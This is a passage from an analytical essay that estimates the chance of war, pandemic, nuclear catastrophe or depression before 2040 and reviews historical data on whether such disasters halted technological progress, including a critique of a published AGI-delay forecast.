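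If dangers usually fade like this, forecasters' views should count for more until about 2030, and historical rates should count for more after that. But the dispute over Taiwan may not fade so quickly. If the risk in the example stayed at 4% a year, the total risk over 13 years would be 41%. Neither a good record on one-year forecasts nor the base rate shows whether the risk will fade or stay constant.

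## The chance that at least one occurs before 2040

Adding the chances of a great-power war, a nuclear catastrophe, a pandemic and a depression would overstate the chance that at least one occurs, because two of them could happen in the same 13 years and one could cause another.

If the events are independent, the chances of avoiding each one multiply. For events with chances p₁ to pₙ,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

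Suppose the chance before 2040 is 10% for a great-power war, 5% for a 1918-scale pandemic and 8% for a global depression. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92, or 21%.

However the events are linked, the chance of at least one is between 10% and 23%. The lower bound is the largest single chance, that of a war, because a war alone would count as at least one event. The upper bound is the sum of the individual chances, which the combined chance would reach only if no two of the events ever happened in the same period. Assuming independence gives a result close to the upper bound because two unlikely events rarely happen in the same period.

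### Why clustering lowers the chance of at least one

If a war happens in 100 of 1,000 possible versions of the next 13 years, a depression in 80 and a pandemic in 50, there are 230 disasters in all. If the disasters are independent, they are spread over 213 versions, 16 of which have two or more. At the other extreme, depressions happen only in versions with a war, and pandemics only in versions with both a war and a depression. Then all 230 disasters fall in 100 versions, 80 of which have at least two and 50 of which have all three.

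A more realistic case lies in between. If half of the wars came with a depression, and the three individual chances stayed the same, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 21% to 17%, and the chance of two or more would rise from 1.6% to 5.4%. Half may be too high, since of the seven great-power wars since 1870, only the two world wars came with a worldwide economic collapse.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of link between failures. One failure can cause another, as when a war cuts off trade and starts a depression. Failures can also share a cause without affecting each other, as when hostility between the United States and China makes a war more likely and an epidemic harder to contain. Both kinds of link make failures tend to occur together. One disaster could also make another less likely, since a government busy with a pandemic might postpone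 an invasion. But in the example, even the strongest links of that kind could raise the chance of at least one disaster only from 21% to 23%.

The strength of the links between these risks is hard to measure. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) builds a model from expert ratings published by the World Economic Forum. The experts rated how likely each global risk is and how much it would influence the others. Their ratings record what they believe about the links, and too few joint disasters have occurred to check those beliefs.

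### Counting one disaster twice

Two of the estimates can also cover the same event. A nuclear war between Russia and NATO would be both a great-power war and a nuclear catastrophe, so treating the two estimates as independent would count it twice.

The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues spread the risk of nuclear catastrophe roughly evenly over five conflicts. Only two of these, Russia against NATO and China against the United States, would be great-power wars by definition. A war in Korea would become one if China joined in, as it did in 1950. Wars between India and Pakistan or Israel and Iran probably would not become great-power wars. An even split therefore puts 40–60% of nuclear catastrophes in great-power wars, so about half of the nuclear risk has to be added to the risk of great-power war.

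Depressions overlap with wars even more clearly. Of the 169 output depressions that Barro and Ursúa list by period, 52 happened during one of the world wars. Many of the countries affected weren't fighting. During the First World War, output per person fell by 26% in the Netherlands, 19% in Switzerland and 15% in Sweden, though all three were neutral. Output fell by an average of 27% in depressions in countries at war, compared with 13% in other depressions. An expanded version of *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, with data from 30 countries, links war to 41% of the depressions that coincided with a crash. A rate based on all recorded depressions therefore partly reflects how often wars occurred.

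Such events can be hard to separate, as the years from 1914 to 1921 show. The First World War began in 1914, the influenza pandemic in 1918 and a slump in 1920. The war's crowded camps and troopships helped spread the virus, and *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions* says influenza probably drove the fall in the American economy between 1917 and 1921.

*Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters* (Huang, Jin and Zhou, 2025) uses the economic records of 42 countries to estimate the probability that the world was in a disaster in each year from 1833 to 2014. The estimate stays above 25% from 1913 to 1921, so these data don't separate the First World War, the 1918 flu pandemic and the postwar slump.

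The years from 1929 to 1945 are more ambiguous. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, but most countries had begun to recover long before the Second World War. In Huang and colleagues' results, the chance that the world was in a disaster is above 25% in 1930–33 and again in 1939–45, and between those periods it falls below 10% only in 1935. This suggests one long crisis, although the estimate for each year also uses data from later years, so the figures for 1936–38 may partly reflect the war that followed.

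The estimate depends heavily on how we group these events. If we count the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, the slump of 1920–21 and the Great Depression separately, there are five events in 157 years. The formula for few events, with a = 1/2, then gives a 35% chance of another before 2040. If we group them into two clusters, 1914–21 and 1929–45, the chance that a new cluster begins by then is 18%. If we count the Great Depression and the Second World War as separate clusters, there are three clusters and the chance is 24%.

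One way to avoid double counting is to put the events in order and estimate the chance of each, assuming none of the earlier ones happens. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each event then gives the chance of avoiding them all, even if the events are linked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this method, with a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war, 90% by pandemics and 95% by depressions. This implies a 40% chance that at least one of the three delays AGI past 2043, but it doesn't count events that occur without causing such a delay.

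### Low, middle and high estimates

The next table puts great-power war first and then adds only the part of each other risk that falls outside such a war.

| Event before 2040 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 3% | 10% | 23% |
| Nuclear catastrophe outside a great-power war | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 1918-scale pandemic | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
| Global depression without a great-power war | 4% | 8% | 11% |
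| **At least one** | **9%** | **21%** | **37%** |

The inputs come from these sources:

- **War.** The low figure is the lowest of the estimates that allow for a fall in risk after 1945, and the middle figure is the midpoint of their 3–17% range. The high figure assumes that the rate of two wars a century, from 80,000 Hours, still holds.
- **Nuclear catastrophe.** The low and middle figures are half of the superforecasters' 0.6% and the experts' 3%, both from Williams and colleagues. The high figure is half of 7%, the top of the range based on the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and Hellman's odds of escalation.
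- **Pandemic.** The low figure is Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate, the high one comes from Madhav and colleagues' simulations, and the middle one is roughly halfway between them.
- **Depression.** All three figures are based on Barro and Ursúa's data. The low figure assumes that the Great Depression just missed the definition of a global depression. The other two count it, and the high one also adds half an imaginary event.

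The middle estimate is most sensitive to the chance of war. Metaculus' forecasts together imply about an 18% chance that the United States fights either China or Russia before 2040, compared with the 10% used here. Using 18% instead raises the chance of at least one disaster from 21% to 28%.

The low and high estimates are unlikely to be right, because each requires every input to be at the same end of its range. They aren't absurd, though, since some assumptions affect several inputs. For example, someone who thinks the world became much safer after 1945 has reason to choose low figures for war, nuclear catastrophe and depression.

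### The threshold matters more than the method

Returning to the example with three events, we can change one assumption at a time and compare the results.

| What changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| **Severity** | |
| A pandemic only has to match COVID-19 (17% instead of 5%) | 31% |
| A war has to kill more than a million soldiers (2% instead of 10%) | 14% |
| **Method** | |
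| The chances are added instead of multiplied | 23% |
| Half of the wars come with a depression | 17% |
| The depression count includes a whole imaginary event (15% instead of 8%) | 27% |

The 17% is near the middle of the 10–25% range for a severe pandemic, and the 2% assumes that a fifth of great-power wars are as deadly as the world wars. Changing the severity of a single event gives results from 14% to 31%, compared with 17% to 27% for the changes in method. The choice of prior for depressions has almost as large an effect as the stricter definition of war.

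If a pandemic only has to be as severe as COVID-19 to count, the chance that at least one of the four kinds of event occurs before 2040 rises from 9% to 16% in the low estimate, from 21% to 32% in the middle one and from 37% to 50% in the high one. If every hostile nuclear detonation also counts, instead of only nuclear catastrophes, a 7% chance of nuclear use would raise the middle estimate only from 32% to at most 36%, even if none of those detonations happened in a great-power war.

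A stricter threshold doesn't always change the result. If a depression were defined as a fall of at least 15% instead of 10%, all four large economies that had one in the early 1930s would still qualify, so the number of global depressions would stay at one.

### Thirteen-year windows since 1870

One way to compare these estimates with the past is to ask how often at least one such disaster began within a 13-year window. The years 1870 to 2026 contain 145 overlapping 13-year windows, from 1870–82 to 2014–26. Each window counts once, however many disasters begin in it. Adding the slump of 1920–21 or the atomic bombings of 1945 to the list does not change the result, because every window that contains either one also contains the start of another disaster on the list.

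| Disasters counted | Windows in which at least one began | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression | 38 | 26% |
| The same, plus all other great-power wars | 60 | 41% |
| The same, plus COVID-19 | 67 | 46% |
| The same, plus the influenza of 1889–90 | 80 | 55% |

The second row most closely matches the definitions behind the 21% estimate. Its figure falls to 34% if the Korean War doesn't count as a great-power war. The influenza of 1889–90 is a borderline case. By the usual estimate, it killed about a million people, or about 0.07% of a world population of about 1.5 billion. COVID-19's reported deaths were a larger share, roughly 0.09%, but they came over more than three years, compared with about two for the influenza, so the yearly rates are similar. COVID-19's yearly rate of excess deaths was much higher.

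Choosing the disasters by hand could bias the count. Huang and colleagues' results provide a check because their dates come from a statistical model of national accounts. They identify three periods since 1870 with at least a 25% chance of a world disaster, beginning in 1913, 1930 and 1939. At least one of these starting years falls in 35 of the 133 windows their data cover. That is 26%, the same share as in the first row. They put the chance for the financial crisis of 2008–10 at only about 3%.

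The share of windows in which a disaster began fell sharply after 1945. Under the definitions in the second row, it was 72% for windows starting in 1945 or earlier (55 of 76) and 7% for those starting later (5 of 69). The Korean War accounts for all five later cases. Including COVID-19 raises the later share to 17%.

| Pandemics counted | Low estimate | Windows starting after 1945 | High estimate | All windows since 1870 |
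|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918-scale | 9% | 7% | 37% | 41% |
| COVID-scale | 16% | 17% | 50% | 46% |

The low estimates are close to the record since 1945, and the high ones to the record since 1870. This doesn't confirm either set, because many of the inputs come from the same history. The low estimates are reasonable if the decades since 1945 are the right reference class, and the high ones are reasonable if those decades were lucky. The middle estimate of 21% is a compromise between the two views.

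The windows also overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than the same number of separate windows would. Only 12 separate 13-year periods fit in the record, counting back from 2026. By the definitions in the second row, a disaster began in five consecutive periods, from 1897 to 1961, and in none of the others.

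## How often past wars, pandemics and depressions halted technological progress

The world wars, the Great Depression and the pandemics of the past century do not seem to have halted progress at the world's technological frontier, though they killed many millions of people and ruined whole industries. Both wars probably slowed productivity growth in the United States, and they stopped progress for years in some other countries. These conclusions depend on how we measure progress, and the usual measures differ most for the 1930s and 1940s.

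### Patents, productivity and prices

Patents are the easiest measure of technological progress to count. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) lists applications for every year from 1840 to 2007. Each application claims something new, so a fall in the yearly number suggests that progress has slowed. The count would show a halt only if applications almost disappeared, and inventors still filed 45,493 in 1943, the lowest year of the Second World War.

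Patent applications also change for reasons unrelated to invention. American applications rose by 12% in 1995 and fell by 8% in 1996, because many inventors hurried to file before a new law changed how long patents last. WIPO (2020), the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that world applications fell by 3% in 2019, before the pandemic, only because Chinese residents filed fewer. Excluding China, they rose by 2.3%. Baker's *Patent Applications Drop 9.0 Percent in 2025* reports that American applications fell by 9% in 2025, the year that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

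Counts of patents granted are a worse measure than counts of applications, because the patent office takes months or years to examine an application. Between 1929 and 1932, grants rose by 18% while applications fell by 25%. Wartime secrecy also delays grants. During the Second World War, the American government ordered inventors to keep thousands of applications secret, and the office couldn't grant those patents until the orders ended. The office granted fewer patents in 1947 than in any year since 1894.

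Economists prefer to measure technological progress by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and equipment used to produce it. If output grows faster than these inputs, they attribute most of the difference to better technology and organisation. The measure falls when companies keep workers and machines they aren't fully using, so a slump can look like a loss of knowledge. It also reflects average practice, so it misses inventions that have not yet spread.

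The third option is to follow the price or performance of one technology, such as the cost of a calculation. This comes closest to measuring the technological frontier. However, the researcher has to choose the technology, and most technologies with long records are ones that succeeded.

### Eight events scored by one rule

The next table applies the same rule to each event.

1. An event is a halt if neither productivity nor any of the technologies tracked here improved for at least two years.
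2. If it isn't a halt, the verdict depends on productivity growth in the period around the event, compared with the period before. A fall of more than a fifth is a slowdown, and a rise of more than a fifth is an acceleration.
3. If no productivity figure isolates the event, the one-fifth threshold applies to patent applications instead.

The threshold is a fifth because good estimates of productivity growth for the same period can differ by about that much. The figures up to 1941 come from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017). Those for the Second World War come from *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) and cover the private economy outside farming.

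| Event | Main figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | US productivity growth of 0.64% a year in 1909–19, down from 0.93% in 1899–1909 | Slowdown |
| 1918 influenza | US patent applications down 15% in 1918, up 34% in 1919 | No visible change |
| Great Depression | US productivity growth of 1.86% a year in 1929–41, up from 1.63% in 1919–29; patent applications down 37% by 1933 | No visible change |
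| Second World War | US productivity growth of 1.29% a year in 1941–48, down from 2.31% in 1929–41 | Slowdown, but acceleration in computing |
| 1957 influenza | US patent applications down 1% in 1957, up 4% in 1958 | No visible change |
| 1968 influenza | US patent applications up 9% in 1968 | No visible change |
| 2008–09 financial crisis | International patent applications down 4.5% in 2009 | No visible change |
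| COVID-19 | World patent applications up 1.6% in 2020 | No visible change |

Almost all of these figures are American, because the United States has the best long records and was at or near the technological frontier throughout. It was also the large economy that the world wars damaged least. The least damaged country is the right one to look at here, because a halt means that progress stopped at the frontier, but the same choice would seriously bias a study of what war does to an average country.

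In the ten years from 1909, American productivity rose by about as much as it would have in seven years at the earlier rate. In the seven years from 1941, it rose by about four years' worth. Progress did not halt in either period, but the country lost roughly three years of it each time, which could be enough to delay a technology that was due near the end of the period. The first figure is less certain because the period began five years before the First World War, and some of the slowdown may have come before the war.

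A slowdown of this kind can happen without a disaster. In Bakker and colleagues' long series, growth fell most steeply after 1973, from 2.21% a year to 0.48%, which was lower than in the decade of the First World War. The oil shocks of the 1970s probably contributed, but they were much smaller disasters than either world war.

The 2008–09 economic crisis is the most debatable case. International patent applications fell in 2009 for the first time in three decades, according to Mara's *First-Ever Drop In Filings Under Patent Cooperation Treaty Seen In 2009* (2010), but WIPO's *Signs of Recovery Emerge after Economic Crisis Hits Innovation & IP Filings* (2010) describes a recovery beginning the next year.

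Productivity growth did slow, and stayed slow for much longer. According to *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, however, the American slowdown began before the crisis, in industries that make or heavily use information technology. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) still treat the crisis as one of two competing explanations for slow productivity growth across the advanced economies, since it hit all of them after 2007. If they eventually conclude that the crisis was the cause, it would count as having slowed technological progress, but not as having halted it.

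In 2020 the world economy had its deepest contraction in decades, yet patent applications grew. In 2008–09, by contrast, they had fallen sharply, according to WIPO. Vaccine development sped up in the pandemic. Companies developed, tested and began distributing COVID-19 vaccines within a year, while earlier vaccines had usually taken several.

### The 1930s: fewer patents, more progress

American patent applications fell 37% between 1929 and 1933, from 89,752 to 56,558, according to the Patent Office's table, though the fall is sometimes given as more than 40%. Applications then recovered slightly, fell again as war approached, and by 1943 were 49% below their 1929 level. They did not pass the 1929 level until 1965. Patent applications are a poor guide to invention on their own, because the first electronic computers, the transistor and the jet airliner all appeared during those 36 years.

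Field studied the same years and concluded nearly the opposite, that 1929–41 was the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. He used data that the economist John Kendrick published in 1961. Kendrick had found that productivity grew more slowly in the 1930s than in the 1920s, at 1.6% a year against 2%, but his calculation ended in 1937, when 14% of workers were unemployed and many factories were partly idle. Field measured growth from 1929 to 1941, when unemployment was down to 10%, and got 2.3% a year.

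The country was already preparing for war by 1941, but Field seems right that too little military spending had taken place for lessons from war production to have spread through the civilian economy. Only 2.5% of the military spending of 1941–45 had occurred by the end of 1941. The build-up did bring idle factories back to work, but this only makes 1941 a fairer comparison with 1929.

Bakker and colleagues reject Field's claim that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in US economic history. They agree with Kendrick that output per hour in the private economy grew by 2.48% a year over those years, but they attribute less of that growth to technology than he did.

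| Contribution to yearly growth, 1929–41 | Kendrick's data | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More or better equipment | 0.04 points | 0.15 points |
| More skilled workers | 0.16 points | 0.46 points |
| Total factor productivity, what is left over | 2.27 points | 1.86 points |

The main difference is that Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for workers within an occupation becoming better educated. This omission matters because the share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. After the correction, growth in 1929–41 is lower than in 1948–60 (1.98%) and 1960–73 (2.21%).

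Field later added a correction for factories still idle in 1941, which would raise productivity growth from 1.86% to about 2.3% a year and restore the 1930s to first place. Bakker and colleagues reject the correction because wages were rising by more than 10% a year in 1941, a sign that few usable workers were left. Their argument is more convincing than Field's. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field 2026) nevertheless repeats his claim and puts productivity growth at almost 3% a year.

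This disagreement hardly affects whether the Depression halted technological progress, because both sides find that productivity grew about 14% faster in 1929–41 than in 1919–29. Another economist, Robert Gordon, thinks companies kept old equipment longer in the 1930s, so the usual data understate how much equipment they had. Bakker and colleagues calculate that correcting for this would lower their growth estimate for 1929–41 by 0.18 percentage points to 1.68%, still slightly above their figure for the 1920s.

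An average over 12 years could hide a shorter halt. If productivity had not grown at all from 1929 to 1933, growth of 2.8% a year over the next eight years would have produced the same average. Measured productivity in manufacturing fell in those four years, but Bakker and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the fall to companies keeping workers and machines they had no use for at the time.

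Industrial research also grew during the Depression, which makes a halt in technological progress in those years unlikely. According to Field, the number of scientists and engineers doing industrial research rose by 73% between 1929 and 1933, while employment in other occupations collapsed. Industrial research employed 10,918 people in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, slightly more than the 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. Three lists of major innovations, compiled by different historians, all have a peak in the 1930s.

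Patents fell even though research was growing, largely because independent inventors lost their funding. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2020), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, compared parts of the United States where the crisis was more and less severe. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*, they classed a county as highly distressed if it had bank deposits suspended between 1930 and 1933. Patents by independent inventors fell by 13% more in those counties than elsewhere, and the gap lasted for seven decades.

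The lost patents were mostly minor. Babina and colleagues report that the decline was larger among young, inexperienced inventors and for lower-quality patents. An earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, found no observable change in how often later patents cited those from distressed areas. The Depression therefore seems to have destroyed a system in which local investors backed individual inventors, while having little effect on the inventions that others built on.

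### Why war slowed productivity while weapons improved

The Second World War sped up technology in some fields. American factories needed far less labour to build an aircraft in 1944 than in early 1942, and in one ten-month period the hours needed to build a Victory cargo ship fell by half. The war also brought advances in radar, atomic energy, aeronautics and the mass production of penicillin.

The rest of the economy did much worse. Field cites a government study in which output per hour outside the munitions industries fell in 1942 and 1943, levelled off, and recovered in 1945. Even within munitions, output per hour rose by only about 25% from 1939 to 1944. In his 2026 article, he says overall manufacturing productivity "plummeted" between 1941 and 1945.

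He attributes this to companies having to switch from products they knew well to ones they didn't. What they learned about bombers and landing craft was of little use after the war. Shortages made this worse. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off 97% of America's natural rubber, and companies that feared running out of parts hoarded them, which left others with too few. The number of industrial researchers also grew more slowly during the war than in the 1930s, and federal spending on non-military research fell.

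So one measure of manufacturing stopped improving for more than two years. The war still doesn't count as a halt, because the most advanced technology kept improving in the fields that governments funded. Someone interested in the living standards of ordinary families might reasonably count it as one. The effect of a future war on AI would depend on whether governments funded it, and they would probably give it priority.

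The First World War had a similar pattern. According to Bakker and colleagues, productivity in American manufacturing did not grow from 1909 to 1919, but it grew by 6.7% a year in transport equipment, mostly cars, and by 7.6% in electric utilities.

### Did computing run on undisturbed?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long argued that world events don't affect progress in computing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes a graph of computing power per dollar that rises smoothly for 110 years, starting with the machines used for the 1890 American census. He says it shows no trace of the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War. If true, this would be a good reason to think disasters hardly affect AI, which depends on cheap computing.

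Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from calculation by hand to the personal computers of 2006. The table converts his logarithmic rates into yearly percentage falls in the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | World wars, 1918 influenza, Great Depression |
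| 1945–55 | 36% | Korean War |
| 1955–65 | 35% | 1957 influenza |
| 1965–75 | 30% | 1968 influenza |
| 1975–85 | 19% | None |
| 1985–95 | 52% | None |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | None |

There was hardly any progress before 1945 for a disaster to interrupt. The estimated fall in costs of 0.6% a year has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the true trend could have been anything from a fall of 2.6% a year to a rise of 1.4%. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. If costs were falling by 1% a year, a four-year halt would have left them about 4% higher than otherwise, a difference too small to detect in such data. Nordhaus also gives only one summary figure for the whole of 1900–39. His series therefore cannot confirm Kurzweil's claim about the First World War or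 the Depression, and it contradicts the idea of a smooth curve.

The trend broke in about 1944. Nordhaus can't distinguish that year from its neighbours, but the timing suggests that the Second World War had some effect. Armies needed to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, so they paid for electronic machines that no company would have bought in 1939. The American army, for example, commissioned ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, for artillery calculations. Electronic computers would surely have come without the war, though perhaps several years later. The war also set back at least one project in Germany, where bombing destroyed Konrad Zuse's pioneering Z3 computer in 1943.

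Since 1945 Kurzweil's claim has held up much better. Computing costs fell quickly in the decades of the Korean War and both influenza pandemics, and none of the listed disasters occurred in the decade when costs fell most slowly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extend the comparison to cloud computing and newer types of chip, and find that costs fell rapidly until the mid-2010s and more slowly after that. The financial crisis of 2008–09 therefore left no visible break in the trend, and the slowdown began several years before COVID-19.

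The computing used to train AI models also kept growing during the pandemic, despite lockdowns and the chip shortage of 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, or eight times as many, which is growth of about threefold a year. (Both figures use the standard approximation of six calculations per model parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data.) Training computation depends on how much companies spend as well as on how good their chips are, so this growth is weak evidence about progress in chips.

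The disasters since 1945 were all mild compared with the world wars, and none destroyed an important part of the computing industry. Technology's continued progress since then is therefore evidence about the effects of influenza pandemics and recessions, but not much about those of a war that damaged the industry's factories.

### Countries and industries that did stop

A world war can halt technological progress in one country while it continues elsewhere. After 1945 the Allies banned aircraft production in Germany until 1955 and in Japan until 1952, and restricted German research in fields such as rocketry and nuclear physics. Both countries had been at or near the frontier in aviation. Progress probably halted more broadly in Russia after 1917, when revolution and civil war followed the First World War.

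Technology kept advancing partly because engineers moved to other countries. Igor Sikorsky and Vladimir Zworykin left Russia after the revolution and later worked in the United States, where Sikorsky developed helicopters and Zworykin developed electronic television. Wernher von Braun's team, which had built Germany's V-2 rockets, went on to design the rocket that took American astronauts to the Moon.

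The ruined countries could also copy what others had developed in the meantime. Field notes that the other rich countries mostly closed the productivity gap with the United States in the three decades after the war. Neither emigration nor copying would help much if a disaster ruined all the leading countries at once.

A single field of technology can stop advancing without any disaster. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972, and for more than 50 years nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit again. The United States had reached its political goal and no longer wanted to pay. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Judged by how far people can go, crewed spaceflight halted for half a century, while computing and most other technologies kept improving.

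Nobody has a complete list of technologies from which to calculate how often they stall. The closest substitute is the 38 American industries whose productivity Bakker and colleagues estimate.

| Period | Industries in which productivity fell | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 5 of 38 | 13% |
| 1909–19 | 13 of 38 | 34% |
| 1919–29 | 2 of 38 | 5% |
| 1929–41 | 5 of 38 | 13% |

The decade of the First World War stands out, while the Depression was no worse than the first decade of the century. The 13 industries included chemicals and electrical machinery, two of the most advanced of the time. Most of the damage didn't last. Productivity in chemicals, for example, fell by 1.1% a year in 1909–19 but grew by 6.8% a year in the 1920s. Falling productivity doesn't always mean that technology has failed, since a mine becomes less productive as its best ore runs out.

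Productivity in the economy as a whole grew in every one of these periods, but in the worst of them it fell in a third of industries. AI is a single field that depends on a few chip factories, so its chance of stopping in a disaster could be closer to that of a single industry than to that of technology as a whole.

### What share of disasters halt progress?

None of the eight events halted the world's frontier, but eight is a small number. If a share s of such disasters cause a halt, and they are independent, the chance of seeing no halt in n disasters is (1 − s)^n. The largest share that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

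s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With six events, that is 39%. If 39% of such disasters halted progress, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six would do so.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a best estimate, rather than an upper limit, of the chance that such a disaster halts technological progress. It suits this question because each disaster is a natural trial. None of the six events halted progress, so the estimate is 1/8, or about 13%.

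The next table shows both numbers for different ways of counting. The fifth and sixth rows use the same five events as the third.

| What counts | Halts | Laplace's rule | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World frontier, all eight events | 0 of 8 | 10% | 31% |
| Without the 1957 and 1968 influenzas | 0 of 6 | 13% | 39% |
| Also without 2008–09 | 0 of 5 | 14% | 45% |
| The First World War and 1918 influenza as one event | 0 of 4 | 17% | 53% |
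| A halt in American manufacturing productivity is enough | 2 of 5 | 43% | 81% |
| A halt in at least one great power is enough | 2 of 5 | 43% | 81% |

The third row best matches the disasters defined in the earlier sections, since the 1957 and 1968 influenzas and the 2008–09 crisis were too mild to meet those definitions. It gives a 14% chance that such a disaster halts technological progress, or 8% with a prior that adds half an imaginary halt and half an imaginary non-halt. A reasonable estimate for disasters like those since 1914 is therefore about one in ten, though the record can't rule out a chance of almost one in two.

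Adding the five smaller great-power wars since 1870, such as the Russo-Japanese War, would give no halts in ten events and lower the limit to 26%. That figure would be misleading, because those wars were too local to threaten the technological frontier, and we can learn almost nothing from them about larger wars.

The one-in-ten estimate also treats all disasters alike, regardless of severity. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity over six years, and the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 2%. The sample contains no nuclear exchange and no pandemic far worse than that of 1918. A disaster several times as deadly as the war or the influenza would have no precedent in the sample, and its chance of causing a halt would almost certainly be higher than one in ten.

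The historical record would contain no disaster that ended industrial civilisation, however likely one had been, because nobody would have been left to compile the record. This problem affects only the most extreme outcomes. People would have recorded a halt of two or even ten years, so the absence of one since 1870 is evidence that such halts are rare.

Some earlier regional halts lasted longer. When the palace societies of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write and did not regain it for about four centuries. Writing survived in Egypt and the Near East, and the Greeks adapted their alphabet from the Phoenicians. The recovery depended on other societies that had kept the technology, as it did after 1945.

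In both world wars the United States had a large industrial economy that no enemy could reach, and research continued there while Europe fought. The main reason for caution about nuclear war is that a full-scale one would probably strike the United States, and might also strike Europe, Russia and China, where most of the world's other advanced research takes place.

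## From a catastrophe to a delay in AI: a published calculation and its critics

For a 2023 essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote one of the few published calculations that link disasters to a delay in AI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. By multiplying ten probabilities, they estimated a 0.4% chance that it would exist by 2043.

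Five of the ten probabilities are for technical steps, such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and making enough chips, and their product is 1.1%. Two are for avoiding delays that people or AI systems choose, and the last three are for avoiding derailment by wars, pandemics and depressions.

| Disaster | Chance it happens by 2043 | Chance it derails AI if it happens | Chance of derailment |
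|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic | 18% | Not given | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3%, before allowing for AI | Not given | 5% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Together these give a 40% chance that at least one disaster derails AI. Most of that comes from war, without which the chance would be 14%. Even with no disasters, the final estimate would be only 0.7%, so they are not the main reason it is so low. But the 40% can be applied to any other AI forecast, so it is worth checking separately.

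### Where the inputs came from

For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on other people's forecasts, which gave a 20–45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 36–71% chance of a conflict over Taiwan within 15 years. Both ends of the Taiwan range are doubtful. The high end comes from surveys in which 6–11% of respondents predicted a conflict within the next year. It treats that share as a yearly probability, which is the same mistake as reading the UN survey's 36% as the chance of a major war. The low end takes the superforecasters' 14% chance of a conflict within five years and extends it to 15, but their question was about a conflict with at least 100 deaths, which might not destroy any chip factories.

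They themselves leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The chance of at least one is between 30% and 40%, depending on how much the two overlap. Their final 40% therefore adds at most 10 percentage points for AI's effect on the risk of war, although they call that adjustment substantial.

Their table of pandemic forecasts misstates the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within 20 years. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one is 33%, but the table gives 66.8%, which is the chance of none (0.98^20). The error doesn't affect their estimate, which is based on the table's 18% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918.

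That 18% comes from Marani and colleagues' original figures for a world in which outbreaks triple, and the corrected figures lower it to 7%. If the same share of these pandemics derailed AI, the 5% for natural pandemics would fall to about 2%.

The 5% estimate for derailment by an engineered pandemic can exceed the 3% chance of such a pandemic only if AI makes these pandemics more likely, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect. They considered ranges from 1–3% up to 4–12% and chose a figure in between.

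One critic of the depression estimate argued that perhaps one financial crisis in ten, rather than one in two, would substantially derail AI, because past crises barely affected scientific publishing, the number of researchers or the size of AI models. That seems closer to the historical record, but it lowers the total only from 40% to 37%.

### How much depends on Taiwan

The estimate that a severe war would derail AI in 75% of cases is based mainly on the chip supply. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the advanced AI chips designed by Nvidia and Google. In 2019, 92% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing was in Taiwan.

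An invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production even if nobody bombed a factory. Taiwan's government, TSMC's own staff or the United States might sabotage the machines. Engineers might refuse to work for the new rulers, and foreign suppliers might stop sending neon gas and spare parts or disable the software remotely. Even a peaceful takeover could divert the chips to Chinese buyers. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign factories would take years to replace the lost output, because they have little spare capacity and a chip designed for one company's process has to be reworked for another's.

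The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this conflicts with an earlier step in the same calculation. The war estimate is supposed to apply to a world already on course for transformative AGI, where chip production has grown massively, so Taiwan would probably be far less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that their odds might be too closely tied to where chips were made in 2023.

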